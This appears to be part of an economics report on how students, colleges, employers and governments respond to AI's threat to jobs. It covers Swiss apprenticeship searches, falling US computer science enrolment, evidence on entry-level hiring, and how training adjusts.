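The quickest reaction came from Swiss teenagers. In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) counted daily searches on Switzerland's national platform for apprenticeship vacancies from January 2021 to June 2023. Teenagers use the platform to find open places and employers' contact details, so a search there suggests real interest in an occupation. They usually start looking about a year before the apprenticeship begins and sign contracts from October or November onwards, with a peak in spring. ChatGPT therefore came out while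 many were choosing an occupation to train in for three or four years.

After ChatGPT's launch, searches fell by about 8 log points on average, or roughly 8 percent. They fell by 5 log points for mainly manual occupations and 14 for mainly cognitive ones.

| Main type of task in the occupation | Change in searches (log points) |
|---|---|
| Routine manual | −3.0 |
| Non-routine manual | −6.5 |
| Non-routine cognitive | −11.8 |
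| Routine cognitive | −18.4 |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. Searches also fell by 15 log points for occupations with the highest local-language requirements, compared with 5 for those with the lowest. For mathematics, by contrast, searches fell more for occupations with the lowest requirements. The number of vacancies did not change significantly, so the teenagers were not reacting to a drop in available places.

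These estimates compare searches before and after ChatGPT's launch. Goller and colleagues adjusted for the month, the year, the day of the week, holidays and each occupation's usual popularity, and treated the remaining change as the effect of ChatGPT. They had no unaffected comparison group, since every teenager could hear about ChatGPT at the same time.

The adjustment for years causes another problem. The study seems to have used calendar years, and all of 2023 came after the launch, so the adjustment would remove any lasting change in 2023. The 8 percent figure would then depend almost entirely on how December 2022 differed from what we would expect based on December 2021 and the rest of 2022. Anything else unusual about that month would count as an effect of ChatGPT.

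Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. Searches did not change unusually in the weeks before the launch, and a general dip in interest would probably not have been so much larger in language-heavy occupations.

The journal version, *This time it's different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025), uses stronger methods. One is a difference-in-discontinuity design, which measures the jump at ChatGPT's launch date and subtracts any jump found where ChatGPT could not be the cause, such as on the same date in another year. Searches still fell in the short and medium term, but the number of signed contracts did not. Instead, applicants became weaker, particularly for the commercial employee apprenticeship, the one Swiss firms offer most widely.

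Weaker students seem to have taken some office apprenticeships that stronger students passed up. If office work lasts, the weaker students got a good start that the stronger ones gave up. The teenagers were also quick to see which occupations language models could affect, since their searches matched exposure scores that researchers published only later.

### Computing enrolment in the United States

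American students reacted later. The nonprofit National Student Clearinghouse collects records from colleges with 97 percent of the country's enrolment. The table gives its figures for computer and information science, each compared with the same term a year earlier.

| Term | Four-year colleges | Colleges awarding mainly associate degrees and some bachelor's degrees | Two-year colleges | Graduate level |
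|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | −3.6% | −5.8% (preliminary) | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% | not given |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | not given | −12.3% | −10.4% |

Two reports give different figures for the decline in computing enrolment in fall 2025, and both are correct because they cover different groups. *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) reports a decline of 8.1 percent among undergraduates at four-year colleges, about 606,000 of whom were studying computing. *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) reports a decline of 3.6 percent, the smallest in any group, for only the colleges in the table's third column.

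The confusion probably spread through news reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment is plunging*, set the 3.6 percent beside the 8.4 percent for four-year colleges the following spring, without saying that the two figures covered different colleges. The decline at four-year colleges had barely changed in that half year, but the comparison made it look as if the decline had more than doubled. The spring figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). Higher Ed Dive reported a third, preliminary set of figures for fall 2025, ranging from 5.8 to 15 percent.

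The decline in computing enrolment accelerated in fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, note that only 46 percent of institutions had submitted data. Preliminary figures can change considerably. For fall 2025, they showed undergraduate enrolment growing by 2.4 percent, but the final figure was 1.2 percent. A revision of that size would still leave a double-digit fall in computing.

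If the preliminary rate holds, four-year colleges have about 531,000 computing undergraduates this fall, almost a fifth fewer than two years ago. The number of new students has probably dropped much faster, because most current students chose the subject before the decline began. Suppose a programme had four equal classes in 2024 and nobody left early. An 8.1 percent drop in total enrolment would mean the class entering in 2025 was 32 percent smaller than the one it replaced. A further 12.4 percent drop would make the class entering in 2026 46 percent smaller than a 2024 class.

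MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates fell by 17 percent in a year, to 555, although that was still almost twice as many as in 2015. A journalist looking for a decline would naturally pick colleges like these, so their figures don't establish a national average.

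Of the students who started a computer science bachelor's degree in fall 2024, 85.0 percent were still in college a year later, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields. The rate in engineering was 93.1 percent. The computer science rate had fallen by only 1.3 percentage points in two years, so most of the decline in enrolment must come from students who chose another subject, at the start or later, rather than from students who left college.

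Many of those students have gone into related fields. Programmes in data science and data analytics are growing quickly and had nearly 80,000 students in fall 2025. Even if a quarter of them had joined in the past year, they would offset only 20,000 of the roughly 84,000 students that computing lost at four-year colleges and graduate level. Health programmes at four-year colleges also grew, by 6.2 percent in fall 2026.

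The graduate figures are weaker evidence about AI, because many graduate programmes are shrinking. Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that new full-time enrolment in science, engineering and health programmes fell by 10 percent between 2024 and 2025. International graduate enrolment fell by 5.9 percent in fall 2025, and new caps on graduate student loans took effect a year later. The caps cannot fully explain the decline, because master's enrolment had already fallen by 1.3 percent in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026).

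### A sharp fall in one subject and a small response overall

The response looks much smaller across all subjects. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, built a measure of AI exposure from course descriptions at 1,019 American colleges. It captures how far the tasks that a field teaches, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", overlap with tasks that a language model can speed up. Light then compared enrolment in more and less exposed fields at the same college, before and after ChatGPT. In simplified form, the model is

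ln E(t) = β(t) × X + adjustments

where *E(t)* is a field's enrolment in year *t*, *X* is its exposure in standard deviations, and *β(t)* is the difference in enrolment that goes with one more standard deviation, compared with 2022–23. The adjustments cover each field's usual size at each college and anything that affects the whole college in a given year.

Before ChatGPT, *β* was close to zero, so more exposed fields were not already losing ground to less exposed ones. It turned negative in 2023–24 and reached −1.5 log points by 2025–26. A standard deviation of exposure is a large difference, which Light compares in one place to the gap between skilled trades and computer science, and in another to that between sociology and computer science. In either case, a field as exposed as computer science lost only about 1.5 percent more than the less exposed field. Part of this small effect comes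 from English and other writing-intensive fields, which were shrinking long before ChatGPT.

A Goldman Sachs analysis published the same month found a much larger shift. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10 percent in 2025–26, while health care and engineering grew by about 3 percent on average. The bank's economists measured each major's risk by averaging AI risk scores for the occupations its recent graduates entered. They found no tendency for students to avoid risky majors before 2024–25.

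Both results can hold because Light's figure is an average over all exposed fields, of which computing is only one. Suppose computing makes up a tenth of enrolment in highly exposed fields. If it loses 10 percent of its students and nothing else changes, enrolment in those fields falls by 1 percent. Light also found that computer science's share of enrolment fell in 2025–26, for the first time in twenty years.

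Another difference between the two analyses is that Light counts seats in courses, while Goldman counts majors. A biology student who takes two programming courses adds to Light's figure for computing but not to Goldman's. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes students who want some computing without majoring in it.

The small average also casts doubt on survey estimates of how many students have switched because of AI. If the 16 percent in the Gallup survey applied to all 16.2 million American undergraduates, about 2.6 million would have switched, but computing enrolment at four-year colleges fell by only about 53,000 in fall 2025. Moves in opposite directions cancel out in enrolment totals, but a great many would have to cancel out to hide a change that large.

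### The skilled trades and Britain

Light lists the skilled trades among the fields that gained students, but shorter courses were already growing before ChatGPT. Community colleges had 752,000 students on certificate programmes in fall 2025, 28.3 percent more than in fall 2021, though these programmes cover much besides the trades. AI may have encouraged the shift to shorter courses, but these totals can't show how much.

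British applicants at first moved towards computing. Decision Marketing's *ChatGPT fuels rise in students on computing courses* reports 195,690 applications for computing courses in 2023, 9 percent more than in 2022. Students who had just seen ChatGPT could reasonably have concluded that computing would soon become more valuable. *AI degree applications rise 15%* (2025), from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, reports that computing applications had begun to fall by 2025, although demand for the small number of specialised AI degrees was still growing.

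News about AI can push students in different directions. Within weeks of the news about ChatGPT, Swiss teenagers searched less for apprenticeships in cognitive occupations, while British teenagers applied more to study computing. A Swiss commercial apprentice expects to do the kind of office work that ChatGPT seemed able to take over, whereas a computing student might expect to build such systems.

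### Reacting to forecasts or to present hiring

Employers were still offering as many places as before, so the Swiss students seem to have reacted to what they thought AI would do. American students look more like the ones who left computing after the dot-com crash. Computer science's share of enrolment kept growing in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release. But postings for software developers had peaked in early 2022 and then fallen sharply, so a student choosing in 2025 could see three years of weak hiring.

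The Goldman analysis also found that students moved towards fields whose related occupations had recently seen stronger growth in employment and pay. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei says such adjustments have usually taken a few years, partly because students watch what happens to those who graduate before them.

The growth of data science is also hard to explain as an attempt by students to avoid AI exposure. Light places statistics and data science at the top of the exposure ranking alongside computer science, and Goldman rates statistics among the riskiest majors. Students who move from computing to data science hardly reduce their exposure, but they may believe they are improving their chances of getting the jobs that AI creates.

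Forecasts may still have influenced students' choices in America. In May 2025 the chief executive of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Students who enrolled that autumn had heard both this warning and the news about unemployed graduates. Enrolment totals cannot separate the effects of the two, and students who see weak hiring will probably take the forecast more seriously.

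### Why entry-level jobs weakened

If weak hiring is deterring students, it matters whether AI is the cause. A job shortage caused by high interest rates could end before a new student graduates, but one caused by AI would be more likely to last or get worse.

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced young workers' employment is the 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records for occupations exposed to AI. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not dismissals. It remains when they leave out technology firms and when they account for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates and how easily people can do it from home.

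The best-documented challenge is that conditions for workers in AI-exposed jobs began to worsen before ChatGPT's launch. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. Workers in exposed groups are normally 20 to 80 percent less likely to claim than those in unexposed ones. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before the launch, and did not shrink faster afterwards. In some quarters from 2023 to 2025, it had vanished.

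The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Frank and colleagues find no significant additional change after ChatGPT's release when they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, but a large one when they don't. Researchers who only compare the years before and after November 2022 could therefore attribute harm from higher interest rates to AI.

Other changes affected the same occupations at about the same time. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back, and from 2022 American tax rules made firms spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years. Remote work may also have contributed, because many beginners' jobs are in occupations that moved online, where firms may find it harder to train newcomers and so prefer experienced workers. Frank and colleagues list remote work as a possible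 cause but do not test it against the others. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after adjusting for remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies cover different people. Unemployment insurance claims mostly leave out graduates who have never had a job, so claims could stay flat even if firms stopped hiring beginners and these graduates could not find work.

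Frank and colleagues therefore also examined the first jobs of graduates in 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If a class takes 10 percent of all new jobs in a month but only 9 percent of the exposed ones, its gap is −10. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes at the same stage, and this began before ChatGPT's release. They also got fewer of the well-paid jobs, regardless of how exposed those jobs were, which suggests that the graduate job market had weakened generally.

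Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by Frank and colleagues, also found that postings for exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT's release. Junior and senior postings fell at similar rates, which does not fit the idea that AI replaces beginners first. Another study that Frank and colleagues cite does fit that idea, because it found that firms advertising generative AI roles began to lose junior staff relative to other firms in 2023.

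The slump's early start rules out ChatGPT as the original cause, but AI could still have contributed later. If high interest rates were the main problem, exposed occupations should have recovered after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, even allowing for some delay. Instead, the gap in the payroll records has tended to widen. Frank and colleagues' claims data end in October 2025 and their job data in December 2024, so they don't cover the effects of the much stronger models of 2026. Most plausibly, other forces started the slump and AI now accounts for a growing but unknown share of it.

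### How graduates of exposed courses have fared

Recent computer science graduates have had higher unemployment than graduates of many other subjects. Those who do get exposed jobs have also lost much of the extra pay that such jobs used to offer. Frank and colleagues estimate that before December 2022, starting pay was 0.089 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of exposure. Afterwards it was 0.027 higher, a drop of about 70 percent in the premium. An obsolescence rent would have raised beginners' pay, so the drop also suggests that employers have pulled back more than applicants have. However, the salaries are estimates from a commercial model, not payroll records.

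When the researchers counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, for every class, the graduates of 2023 who took exposed jobs had found them faster than their classmates. In the full data, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs had searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. That comparison can mislead because the researchers had followed the latest classes for a shorter time.

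Frank and colleagues also used 3 million syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can affect. Among graduates who started jobs after ChatGPT's release, those with more exposed coursework found work slightly faster and earned slightly more. The effects are tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a job search 0.024 standard deviations shorter. The syllabi stop in 2017, so the estimates for later graduates rely on what their programmes taught years earlier.

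The coursework analysis adjusts for broad field of study and university, so it mainly compares people who took the same subject in programmes with different content. Computing graduates whose programmes taught more of the exposed skills did no worse than those whose programmes taught fewer. This gives a computing student no reason to avoid programming or writing courses, but little guidance on whether to study computing at all rather than, for example, nursing.

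### Whether the response is too large

Neither the Swiss nor the American figures show a general panic. Swiss employers filled as many apprenticeships as before, and the average shift across American courses is small. The argument that people have overreacted depends on the figures for computing.

Suppose, in the earlier worked example, that the 19 percent shortfall in young workers' employment applied to computing, was permanent, and left one in five graduates with no extra pay from the degree. The average value of the premiums would fall from $340,000 to about $275,000, and a student would still gain $175,000 after costs. Computing would be worth studying for most people who want to. But someone who likes another well-paid subject almost as much has a good reason to switch, and if enough students are in that position, a fall of a fifth in total enrolment is not excessive.

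If entering computing classes have really shrunk by a third to a half, the number of graduates in 2029 and 2030 will fall much further than junior employment has so far. Smaller classes would be sensible if AI keeps removing entry-level work, which the rapid progress of 2026 makes quite possible. If junior hiring instead stays at its present level, a cobweb cycle would begin. The smaller classes would face less competition than today's graduates do, and some of the students who turned away would have given up a good career.

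The evidence so far suggests that American students responded late, and it is too early to call their response an overreaction. The final fall 2026 figures, due in January 2027, will show whether the decline has accelerated, but a count of new entrants by subject would be more useful than another total. With records linking individual workers to their employers' actual use of AI, researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates and remote work. The most direct evidence will come from comparing the post-graduation earnings of students who entered computing in 2025 and 2026 with those of similar students who chose something else.

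## How schools, universities and employers adjust training

Training can lag behind the job market even when students judge that market correctly, because they can enrol only in courses that exist and have room for them. A student who spots a growing field early may still not get a place if colleges expand slowly. Students can also drift into courses that few employers value if colleges keep running them and nothing better is available.

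### From a change in demand to the first graduates

Universities can take years to adjust their training. For example, the University of California, San Diego admitted the first students to its new AI major in autumn 2025. Those who started as freshmen and take the usual four years will graduate in mid-2029, about six and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

Approval accounts for some of the delay. According to *The computer science major is dying* (Hollingsworth, 2026), staff at Virginia Commonwealth University used to need a year and a half to design a course and get it approved, but now need months or, in some cases, weeks.

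Faster approval helps only to a limited extent, because the degree itself takes up most of the delay. Suppose a university decided in March 2022, when postings for software developers were near their peak, to open a new four-year computing programme. If approval took eighteen months, the first students would start in September 2023 and graduate in mid-2027. If it took three months, they would start in September 2022 and graduate in mid-2026. The university would save one year out of just over five, and both classes would graduate into a much weaker market.

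Hiring teachers takes time too. Northwestern University doubled its computing staff to keep up with demand, and then the number of new computing majors began to fall. The extra staff now teach more students from other subjects, and the department is so busy that its chair wants to hire three more professors. Universities can move computing teachers to other courses more easily than graduates can apply a specialised degree to a different career.

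### How closely supply follows demand

American universities produce more graduates in the subjects employers want, after a delay. Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023), in *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, counted online job ads for each major in the places where each university's graduates tend to live. To isolate the effect of demand, they used only the part of each change in ads that came from national growth or decline in particular industries. When ads for a university's chemistry graduates grew by an extra 10 percent over five years, the university awarded roughly 13 percent more chemistry degrees two years later.

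Colleges generally responded more over longer periods, so their response suits lasting changes better than short booms. Degrees in the most expensive third of subjects did not respond over the years studied. The Upjohn Institute's *Colleges respond to employers’ needs, new research finds* lists communications, health and social sciences as the most responsive subjects, and humanities, physical sciences and education as the least.

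These estimates compare universities that teach the same subject, so they do not show that the country trains the right mix of people. Across subjects, degrees and job ads tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.40). Ads for education graduates rose sharply, while education degrees fell by about 26 percent relative to other subjects. Part of the mismatch may come from the ads data, because employers in some fields began advertising online later than those in others.

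Universities fitted in the extra students mainly by filling classrooms. Conzelmann and colleagues found that students took more credits in the growing subjects but the number of classes hardly changed, which implies larger classes. Colleges also relied more on teachers outside the tenure system, whom they can hire and let go more easily.

Light (2024), in *Student Demand and the Supply of College Courses*, examined course catalogues from more than 450 universities. Enrolment is a poor measure of what students want, because a student who finds every programming class full is not counted in programming enrolment. Light therefore estimated demand from job growth in the occupations that each subject's graduates enter. When demand for a subject rose by 10 percent between 2010 and 2018, universities offered 2.6 percent more courses and 6.0 percent more sections (separate classes of the same course).

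The estimates imply that students must want 206 more seats in upper-level courses before an economics department the size of Stanford's adds one course. Students then fill only 114 more seats, and those who wanted the other 92 take something else.

Universities are even slower to cut courses than to add them. When demand for a subject grew 10 percentage points faster than the university's average, the number of courses rose by 3.5 percent, but when it grew 10 points more slowly, the number fell by only 1.7 percent. A university saves little by cancelling a course if it has to keep paying the tenured professor who teaches it. Light found that public universities adjusted their courses less than private ones, although Conzelmann and colleagues found no such difference for degrees.

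Some of this slowness can help by damping the swings between shortage and slump. In the earlier cobweb example, with a *bd* of 1.2, a $5,000 shortage premium led to a $6,000 slump, and the swings grew. If colleges could accommodate only 60 percent of the students' response, *bd* would fall to 0.72, the slump would be $3,600 and the swings would die out. This would hurt the students whom colleges turn away, some of whom would have done well.

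### Caps on computing places

During the computing boom, some universities openly limited places. The University of California, Berkeley changed its requirements for declaring a computer science major because it was short of space, according to GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. At Northwestern, students from other departments sometimes found computing classes full. Other universities set a minimum grade average for entry to popular majors. Conzelmann and colleagues warn that this may widen gaps by race and family background. It favours students who arrive well prepared, who are not always those with the most to gain from the subject.

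Caps also make enrolment a misleading measure of student interest. If 1,000 students apply for 500 places, applications can fall by 40 percent and every place can still be filled. American students may therefore have begun losing interest in computing before enrolment totals showed it. Applications for Berkeley's three main computing majors peaked in 2023, two years before national enrolment clearly fell, although they have declined only slightly from that peak.

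Tighter entry rules can also make student interest appear to fall more than it has. Berkeley's spokesperson said that such rules might explain some of the fall in computer science majors there. Santa Barbara no longer seems to have a queue for computer science. Its admissions director told school counsellors in September 2025 that the campus was struggling to fill its places in the subject.

### What teachers changed after ChatGPT

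Universities can change existing courses as well as open new places. In the 2026 study of AI exposure, Light looked for such changes in syllabi from about 25 universities. Most were in Texas, where state law requires public universities to post syllabi online. Before ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of syllabi had a policy on AI tools. By autumn 2025 more than half did, and most of those policies restricted what students could do.

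Grading changed much less. Between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025, the average weight of essays fell by 11 percent, while participation and presentations together gained about 7 percent. The drop for essays is relative to their earlier weight, so if they made up 5 percent of the average grade before, they would now make up about 4.5 percent.

The pandemic had a far bigger effect. Within one semester, teachers cut the weight of exams in the average grade by about 2 percentage points and raised the weight of homework by a similar amount, and the change lasted for years. The shift was probably larger nationally, because Texan universities went back to classrooms early. In 2022, teachers were therefore relying more than before the pandemic on homework, the kind of work ChatGPT could do.

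Remote teaching made the ordinary classroom exam impossible, so all teachers had to replace it at once, and university leaders told them how. After ChatGPT, by contrast, teachers could keep setting the same essays, although these revealed less about what students had learned. In an interview for Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, Light says that AI tools also keep changing, which makes it hard for teachers to see where their courses are vulnerable.

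Teachers also had a defensible reason to wait and see how AI would affect their students. They should build it into the course if it becomes standard in their students' future jobs, and keep it out if it mainly stops students from learning. The work of redesigning a course seems to explain only part of the delay. Teachers in the most exposed subjects had the most reason to do that work, yet their grading changed only slightly more than other teachers' did.

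This slowness creates a risk for people choosing a degree that is separate from automation. If students let AI do the exercises and employers stop trusting the grades, a degree can lose value even though the occupation survives. Grading weights are an imperfect measure of that risk, since a professor can move an exam from home to the classroom without changing its weight. Light found that unsupervised exams became less common after ChatGPT, but some of that decline may have been a return to normal after the pandemic.

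The content of courses also changes slowly. In 2022–23, 65 percent of upper-level courses in Light's catalogues were at least ten years old, and their descriptions had seldom changed much. New topics came in mainly through new courses. Catalogues may not record a teacher's yearly updates to examples, but they would probably show a major change in what a subject covers.

Vocational training can change more thoroughly when the curriculum is rewritten for every trainee. Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn (2025) argue that new training content lets people learn the latest tools, add skills that complement them and skip tasks that machines are taking over. Germany has legally binding curricula for each training occupation, and updates to them over five decades account for about two-thirds of the shift away from routine skills in vocational training. People who trained under the new curricula earned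 more, by up to 5.5 percent in the occupations most exposed to new technology. Older workers in the same occupations lost pay. So a trainee who chooses the right occupation can still lose out if its curriculum changes just after she finishes.

### New AI degrees and minors

Many American universities have responded to AI by adding new programs instead of revising existing ones. The University of California, the most discussed case, had 12,652 computer science majors in 2025, 6 percent fewer than a year earlier. Numbers fell at every campus except San Diego, the only one that had launched an AI major. Over two years, a fifth of applications to San Diego's computing department were for the new major.

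One campus is weak evidence that an AI major brings students back. San Diego limited the size of the first classes, so the new major may explain only part of the campus's growth. Some of the major's applicants might otherwise have chosen computer science at San Diego, in which case the major changed little except the name of their degree. Others might have gone to another campus, which would raise San Diego's enrollment without adding anyone to the field.

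San Diego's major may not offer new training. It covers the design of AI algorithms and the ethics of using them, both of which a good computer science degree could already include. The useful test is how many of the required courses did not exist before, and whether graduates go on to different work. It is too early to judge the second, because the first four-year class is still a long way from the job market. Some relabelling of existing courses seems likely, but it need not harm students. A degree built from established courses in mathematics and programming teaches more general skills than one built around the AI products of 2025. The danger is that students choose the relabelled degree because they believe it is safer from automation than computer science, when the two may lead to the same jobs.

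Minors and course requirements reach far more people, and sooner, because current students can take them. Virginia Commonwealth has an AI minor for students outside computer science, Purdue has added an AI graduation requirement, and Ohio State requires every student to become fluent in AI. Johnson County Community College, near Kansas City, recently ran a noncredit course that taught non-programmers to build software with AI. The course could start quickly because noncredit courses need less approval.

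Students who are unsure about automation risk much less by taking a minor in AI than by majoring in it. One psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth told Hollingsworth that her minor gave her an edge for graduate programmes on workplace behaviour. If AI tools change completely in three years, she will have wasted a few courses but will still have her psychology degree.

### A planner who teaches what AI makes easy to teach

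The rush to add AI courses might also lead colleges to teach skills that are about to lose their value. *Training for Obsolescence* sets out how this could happen even if schools want the best for their students. A planner divides teaching time *T* between two skills. Skill A might be routine coding and skill B negotiation. The planner spends time *t* on skill A and chooses it to make this sum as large as possible:

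value = p_A × A(t, K) + p_B × B(T − t, K)

*A* and *B* are the amounts of each skill that students learn, *K* is the level of AI, and the two *p*s are what the skills pay. A "naive" planner keeps using the pay from some starting date, while an "informed" planner uses the pay that each new level of AI will bring about.

The result depends on four main assumptions. Students learn less from each extra hour spent on a skill than from the hour before. AI increases how much they learn from an hour of teaching by more for skill A than for skill B. In the workplace, AI lowers the pay for skill A but not for skill B. For an informed planner, the lost pay outweighs the easier teaching. Under these assumptions, as AI improves, the naive planner spends more time on skill A, the informed planner spends less, and the gap between them keeps growing.

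Suppose that learning rises with the square root of teaching time, and that two skills start with equal pay and half the timetable each. AI then lets students learn 20 percent more of skill A in the same time, but cuts its pay by 30 percent. The naive planner raises skill A's share of the timetable to 59 percent, while the informed planner lowers it to 41 percent. If pay fell by only 10 percent, the informed planner would also raise skill A's share, to 54 percent, so it can make sense to teach more of a skill even when AI lowers its pay.

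In the 30 percent case, students taught on the naive timetable lose only 1.6 percent of what their skills could have earned, because they still learn plenty of both skills. If they had to specialise in one skill and the planner picked A, they would lose 16 percent. The naive timetable is therefore much riskier in a narrow vocational course than in a broad one.

In an extension of the model, AI may make basic coding skills more useful and leave experts in demand, while taking over the work of people in between. A naive planner could then train many students to the level that pays worst. Universities designing AI minors should take this possibility seriously, since a few programming courses can take a student past the basics but nowhere near expertise.

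The theory has little data behind it. In a pilot survey, 20 educators each rated how much AI would help in teaching eight skills. *Training for Obsolescence* compares the ratings for 90 skills with an index, built with a language model, of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. The rank correlation was 0.377. Ignoring ties, this means that when educators expected AI to help more in teaching one of two skills, that skill also scored as easier to replace about 69 percent of the time. Both the ratings and the index are opinions about the future.

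The survey supports the idea that skills that are easy to teach may also be easy to automate, but it provides no evidence that schools respond by teaching more of them. Light's findings suggest that most schools would respond slowly, which protects students from this mistake but exposes them to others.

### Ministries and employers as planners

China has something close to the model's single planner. In 2023 the government told universities to adjust about a fifth of their degree programmes by 2025. In the round of changes that the Ministry of Education announced in April 2025, universities opened 1,839 undergraduate programmes, closed 1,428 and stopped admitting students to 2,220. The changes favour fields that the government considers strategic, including AI.

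A ministry can move places between subjects faster than an American university would, but it cannot shorten the degree. It also needs a rule for deciding what to cut. In 2011 the ministry said it would shrink or close majors in which fewer than 60 percent of graduates found work two years running. Under such a rule, poor results for the classes of 2025 and 2026 might lead it to close a four-year course to new students in 2027. Those graduates would have chosen the subject in 2021 and 2022, and the closure would first reduce the supply of graduates in 2031. These delays build a cobweb cycle into the policy. When hundreds of American colleges guess differently, some of their errors cancel out, whereas a ministry's error affects the whole country.

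Employer-led training should suffer less from this problem, because a firm that takes on an apprentice has its own view of the work ahead. But the firm can act on a forecast before any student does, by offering fewer places. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, tested whether firms would do this with recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms. According to the experiment's registered plan, *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* (2024), recruiters had to imagine that an internal analysis predicted no change for two, four or six years, after which machines would take over 20, 40 or 60 percent of a trained specialist's tasks. They then said how many apprentices they would take on this year.

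Firms planned larger cuts in scenarios where automation came sooner or covered more of the work. Large firms planned to cut more than small ones, and the planned cuts were deepest in routine and AI-exposed occupations. Reacting to the date makes sense because an apprentice who starts a four-year course today would finish two years after automation in the earliest scenario and two years before it in the latest.

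Some of the cuts would leave firms short of specialists they still needed. Gschwendt and Schilter distinguish training places that firms cut because they expect to need fewer specialists from those they cut even though they will still need the specialists. The second kind made up less than a third of the average reduction, but a substantially larger share when automation was intensive. A firm can gamble on hiring specialists trained by other firms, but if every firm does this, there will be nobody to hire.

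These were answers to hypothetical scenarios, and real firms have not yet behaved this way on a large scale. Swiss employers offered about 87,000 apprenticeships in 2025 and could not fill 13 percent of them, according to Swissinfo. There was therefore no general shortage of places, though unfilled places in construction do not help teenagers who want office work. In Germany, firms that already trained apprentices and kept using AI between 2019 and 2023 took on about 14 percent more new apprentices. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and those firms seem to have used AI for simple tasks while needing more people with advanced skills.

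Firms also seem to react less when a forecast has no date. *Beliefs about Bots* reports an experiment in which researchers told German tax advisers how much of their profession's work machines could do. The advisers raised their estimates of the risk but did not change their short-term hiring plans. The Swiss recruiters, who were given a date as well as a share of tasks, did change theirs. The two experiments differ in other ways, and nobody can give a real employer a date as firm as the Swiss one. Still, a trainee tax clerk at a firm that has heard only the undated warning may get a place this year and lose it once the firm settles on a date.

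## Policies that could reduce badly timed choices

Giving people better information is the cheapest way to improve career choices, but in the experiments described earlier it changed beliefs more than decisions, and no adviser knows when automation will arrive. Governments can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by making courses easier to enter and leave, sharing the loss when an occupation collapses, or slowing the collapse. The best evaluations of such policies cover American workers who lost their jobs to imports. For students, most of the evidence comes from simulations or from comparisons between kinds of schooling.

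### More places on popular courses

A student who rightly expects a field to last can still miss out if the course is full. *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions* (Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, 2025) estimates the losses from such limits in Denmark, where a central system admits applicants and popular courses require high grades.

The researchers linked Danes' ranked lists of preferred courses to their later jobs and pay, and used the results to build a two-stage model. A school-leaver first picks a field from those that will admit her, weighing the lifetime income she expects against how much she likes the subject. Her field then affects how good she turns out to be at different kinds of work. In each period she chooses an occupation, with a penalty for moving to a new one. Pay in an occupation depends on how many people work in it, so students who crowd into a field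 lower the pay it leads to.

Fields differ greatly in how easily their graduates can leave an occupation. If pay drops by 1 percent for a time, the share of business graduates who leave rises by 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points for graduates of nursing and similar health courses. School-leavers respond to prospects too. If expected lifetime income from a field rises by 10 percent, about 1.4 percentage points more of them choose it. (One passage of the paper implies 4 points, but the estimates for separate groups of students average out at the lower figure.)

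Most students who switch choose a neighbouring subject. When engineering loses value, about a quarter of the students who leave it choose physics, mathematics or life sciences, which together attract only 5.5 percent of all students. Neighbouring subjects often lead to jobs that the same technology could automate, so these students may be less protected than they think.

Smeets and colleagues first simulated changes in admissions without any new technology. Removing the caps on places raised output by 0.3 percent and led 9 percent of students to choose another field. Removing both the caps and the rules that tie some courses to particular school tracks raised output by 1.3 percent and led 20 percent to do so. They then simulated widespread use of language models, which raise productivity more in some occupations than in others.

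| Long-run change after AI arrives | Nobody can change field | Present Danish limits | No caps or school tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who choose a different field | 0% | 3.5% | 26.7% |
| Graduates' average lifetime income | +13.3% | +15.4% | +24.6% |
| Graduates who lose income | 40.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Spread of graduates' incomes | +15.4% | +15.7% | +17.7% |
| Total output | +28.2% | +28.6% | +29.0% |

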